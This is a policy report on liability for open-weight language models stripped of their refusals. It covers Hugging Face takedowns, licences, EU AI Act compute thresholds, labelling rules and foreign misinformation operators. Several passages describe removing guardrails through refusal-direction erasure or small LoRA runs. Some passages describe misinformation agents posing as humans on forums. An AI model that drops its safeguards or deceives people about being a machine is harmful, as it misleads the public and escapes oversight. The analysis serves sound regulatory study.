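Responsibility for an altered open-weight model could fall on the person who altered it, the company that trained the original, the website that hosts the copy, or whoever uses it. As of late 2026, none of them is clearly responsible for the missing guardrails. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, takes down some altered models but leaves thousands of others up. The EU's AI Act has rules for people who modify models, but removing a model's refusals can take less than a millionth of the computation needed for those rules to apply.

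### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves up

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their guardrails. The true number is probably higher, because uploaders choose their own tags. A year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had identified over 11,000 uncensored models by starting from a few known ones and tracing which models people had fine-tuned or merged from others. That count relies on a classifier, so it will contain some errors, but it includes models that nobody advertised as uncensored.

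In May 2026 the law firm Akerman summarised a Financial Times investigation in which a reporter used a tool to remove the guardrails of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. The tool's developer counted more than 3,500 models altered with it and 13 million downloads of those models. Automated systems often download the same model many times, so the number of users is certainly much smaller.

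Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can remove content and suspend accounts, and uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of some kinds of misuse. But removing a model's guardrails doesn't clearly break the rule on hacking, since that isn't the same as designing a model to attack computers.

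In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same uploader's other altered models, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, by the uploader's own count, refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. It also left up models from other uploaders that were openly advertised for offensive hacking. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

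From the outside, the clearest difference between the two versions of GLM-5.3 is how the uploader described them. If a host judges a model's purpose by its label, uploaders can easily get around a rule about purpose. Such a rule is even less useful against propaganda, because an influence operator can use a general model that writes fluently and follows instructions, and doesn't need one advertised for propaganda. GPT-4chan, which Hugging Face disabled in 2022, was an unusual case because its creator had already used it publicly to flood a forum.

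Hugging Face has also enforced its rules unevenly on political matters. It removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes. A co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that the model served "political purposes".

People may also report material to a host for political reasons. In the post *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists*, Nafnlaus (2025) said that someone had reported a dataset for undoing Chinese censorship in AI models. The post doesn't show that Hugging Face acted on the report.

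### Legitimate uses of models without refusals

Security researchers need models that will write attack code so they can test defences. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company says such models can help catch bad actors, and a terrorism researcher says police might use them to simulate attacks. Novelists want convincing villains, and many ordinary users are tired of refusals like the one about the dangers of yoga.

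Some refusals are a form of censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. A host that banned all models modified to remove refusals would have had to ban R1 1776.

Andy Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made such removal much easier, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Arditi would like a middle way in which people can customise a model without removing all its safeguards. R1 1776 comes fairly close to this, since Perplexity targeted one kind of refusal. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't justify the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release.

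Flick's argument is stronger for hacking and weapons than for misinformation. In the StratCom test, DeepSeek-R1 with its guardrails intact wrote misinformation almost as often as a model stripped of its guardrails, so a ban on hosting stripped models would do little to hinder a propagandist.

### Why a takedown doesn't recall copies

In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users had expected the ban and organised an archive. They then uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports.

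Language models are easy to copy. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who downloaded a model before it was taken down can run it indefinitely or upload it elsewhere under another name.

A takedown still makes a model harder to find. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone was a different matter. That difference matters for casual users, but an operation like CopyCop, which has its own server and a programmer, could remove the safeguards itself.

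### What a licence can forbid

The developer of the original model can also set conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, prohibits users from passing off the model's output as human, impersonating people without permission or creating fake online engagement. These terms cover much of what a misinformation agent does, and they apply whether or not anyone has altered the model.

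Meta has enforced its licence against people who remove guardrails. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice* reports that in May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to a project that publishes a tool for this, and the project deleted its altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled. Licences work against people who can be identified and located and who have something to lose in court. The notice could not affect copies on other people's computers or models from other developers, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose licence has no such restrictions.

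### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. This can include people who give a model away. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer rather than the repository is the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Hugging Face therefore doesn't become responsible under these rules for models that others upload.

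People who modify a model become its provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is roughly the danger a very advanced model poses to society at large. Under the Commission's guideline, a change is significant if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations if the original counts as posing systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't.

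For many language models, the Commission suggests estimating the computation as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights much, so $P$ cancels out when a modifier compares the two amounts. The test then comes down to whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

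Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose someone removes its refusals with a LoRA run that processes a million tokens, which is a high estimate for about a hundred examples.

| Training | Tokens | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations |
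| Small LoRA run | 1 million | $4.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations |

The fine-tuning run would need five million times as much compute to reach the threshold. The formula also overstates the run's compute, because LoRA skips some of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. Under the fixed threshold for a model without systemic risk, the run would still need about 700,000 times as much compute. Removing the guardrails by erasing the refusal direction involves no training.

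Installing guardrails also takes little computation. Meta used about 100,000 examples in the safety training of Llama 2. If each example had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 100 million tokens, or 0.005 per cent of the two trillion used in pretraining. A threshold based on computation can't detect the loss of guardrails that took so little computation to add.

The European Commission accepts that few current modifications would reach the threshold, and its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A high threshold makes sense for most of the duties involved, which concern technical documents, copyright and summaries of training data, because demanding these from every hobbyist would achieve little. Crossing the threshold wouldn't oblige most modifiers to restore the guardrails, since their duties cover only the changes they made. The modifier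 would have to assess and reduce systemic risk only if the original model posed it.

A stricter reading is possible because the one-third figure is only indicative, the guidelines aren't binding, and the underlying test includes whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the guardrails from a very powerful model does so, however little computation it takes. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

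### Open-source relief and the duty to consider manipulation

The original developer has more obligations, though fewer if the model is open source. A provider that releases a model under a free licence, with its weights and basic information about its design and use, doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or other companies. It also doesn't have to appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

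The licence must be genuinely free. It can contain proportionate safety restrictions, but it can't require the largest users to ask for a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have included such a requirement, so Llama models probably don't qualify.

None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission justifies placing duties on those who modify a model on a large scale by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what they will do. This implies that the original provider should foresee small and common modifications, such as removing refusals.

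The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. This risk covers models that help someone use persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the Code a few months after it stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports, so it must find another way to show that it complies.

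This is the closest the Act comes to requiring misinformation tests before a model's release, but many open-weight models are too small for it to apply. OpenAI has said that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commission's own worked example assumes that an H100 performs up to $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and runs at half that speed on average. On those assumptions, gpt-oss took

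$$2.1\times10^{6} \times 3600 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.5 \approx 3.7\times10^{24}$$

operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but otherwise OpenAI would have had no duty under these rules to test gpt-oss for manipulation.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, which would stop official downloads but leave existing copies running.

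### Labels for AI-generated text

Other parts of the Act cover what people do with a model's output, whichever model they use. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI produced it, and companies that build chatbots have had to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Under the 2026 amendments, the duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content begins later, on 2 December, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

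Under the Commission's guidance on these rules, an AI agent must disclose by default that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with people. A misinformation agent that argues politics on a forum under an invented name breaks both requirements.

Publishers have four exemptions from the duty to label text, according to Montti (2026) in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*. The most important covers text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. That exemption is reasonable for a newspaper that uses AI to tidy its reporters' copy, but CopyCop could hardly rely on it for articles that still contain the model's comments on its instructions.

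Machine-readable marks are also weak protection against someone who runs an open-weight model, because the program that generates the text usually adds the mark, and the operator controls that program. In *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) argues that the rules can improve transparency but can't deal with foreign interference by themselves. The rules may slightly help covert operators if readers who get used to labels begin to assume that unlabelled text comes from a person.

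### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's rules on modified models. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives watched a demonstration of models without guardrails, according to a story carried by both WNYC and Michigan Public.

California has gone further than Congress. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about whether it is a bot. The state's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish safety plans, but it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and financial damage on a scale that misinformation would rarely reach.

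Another California law, as amended in 2025, will bar sites that distribute models from knowingly offering ones that don't add the hidden marks the state requires in images, audio and video. The ban starts in January 2027. The requirement doesn't cover text, so it would do little about altered language models. American law also strongly protects political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes.

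China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are broader. AI services must put visible labels on text as well as images, audio and video, and add hidden marks to the files. Social media platforms must look for those marks and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. A user can ask for text without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. The rules give the authorities considerable control over AI content inside China but offer other countries little protection from operations run from there, especially when the user behind the plan has links to Chinese law enforcement, as in the campaign against Takaichi.

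### Which rules reach a covert foreign operator

The EU's labelling duty legally applies to CopyCop. The AI Act covers users of AI outside the EU when people inside it use the output, and French articles about President Macron plainly concern matters of public interest. But EU regulators can't collect a fine from an operation whose server is in a Moscow apartment, and most of the other rules apply to parties other than CopyCop.

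| Rule | Whom it acts on | Likely effect on an operator abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting policies | Uploaders and sites such as Hugging Face | Makes altered models slightly harder to find |
| Model licences | People whom the developer can identify and sue | Very little |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Original developers and very large-scale modifiers | Might lead to better testing of future models |
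| Labelling duties | AI companies, publishers and users of AI | Applies in the EU and China, but hard to enforce abroad |
| EU Digital Services Act | Large social media platforms | Can reduce the operator's audience |
| Sanctions and website seizures | The operator's staff, money and websites | Direct, but slow and easy to outlast |

The Digital Services Act looks the most useful of these against a misinformation campaign. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts. These duties apply whether the people running the campaign used a modified model, an unmodified one or human writers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under this law, partly because its paid verification badges could mislead users about which accounts were genuine.

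Governments can also act directly against operators they have identified. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses from another Russian network, Doppelganger. Sanctions like those on Dougan make it harder for operators to travel or pay for hosting, and Western companies can learn from them whom they are dealing with, but the sanctions haven't stopped CopyCop.
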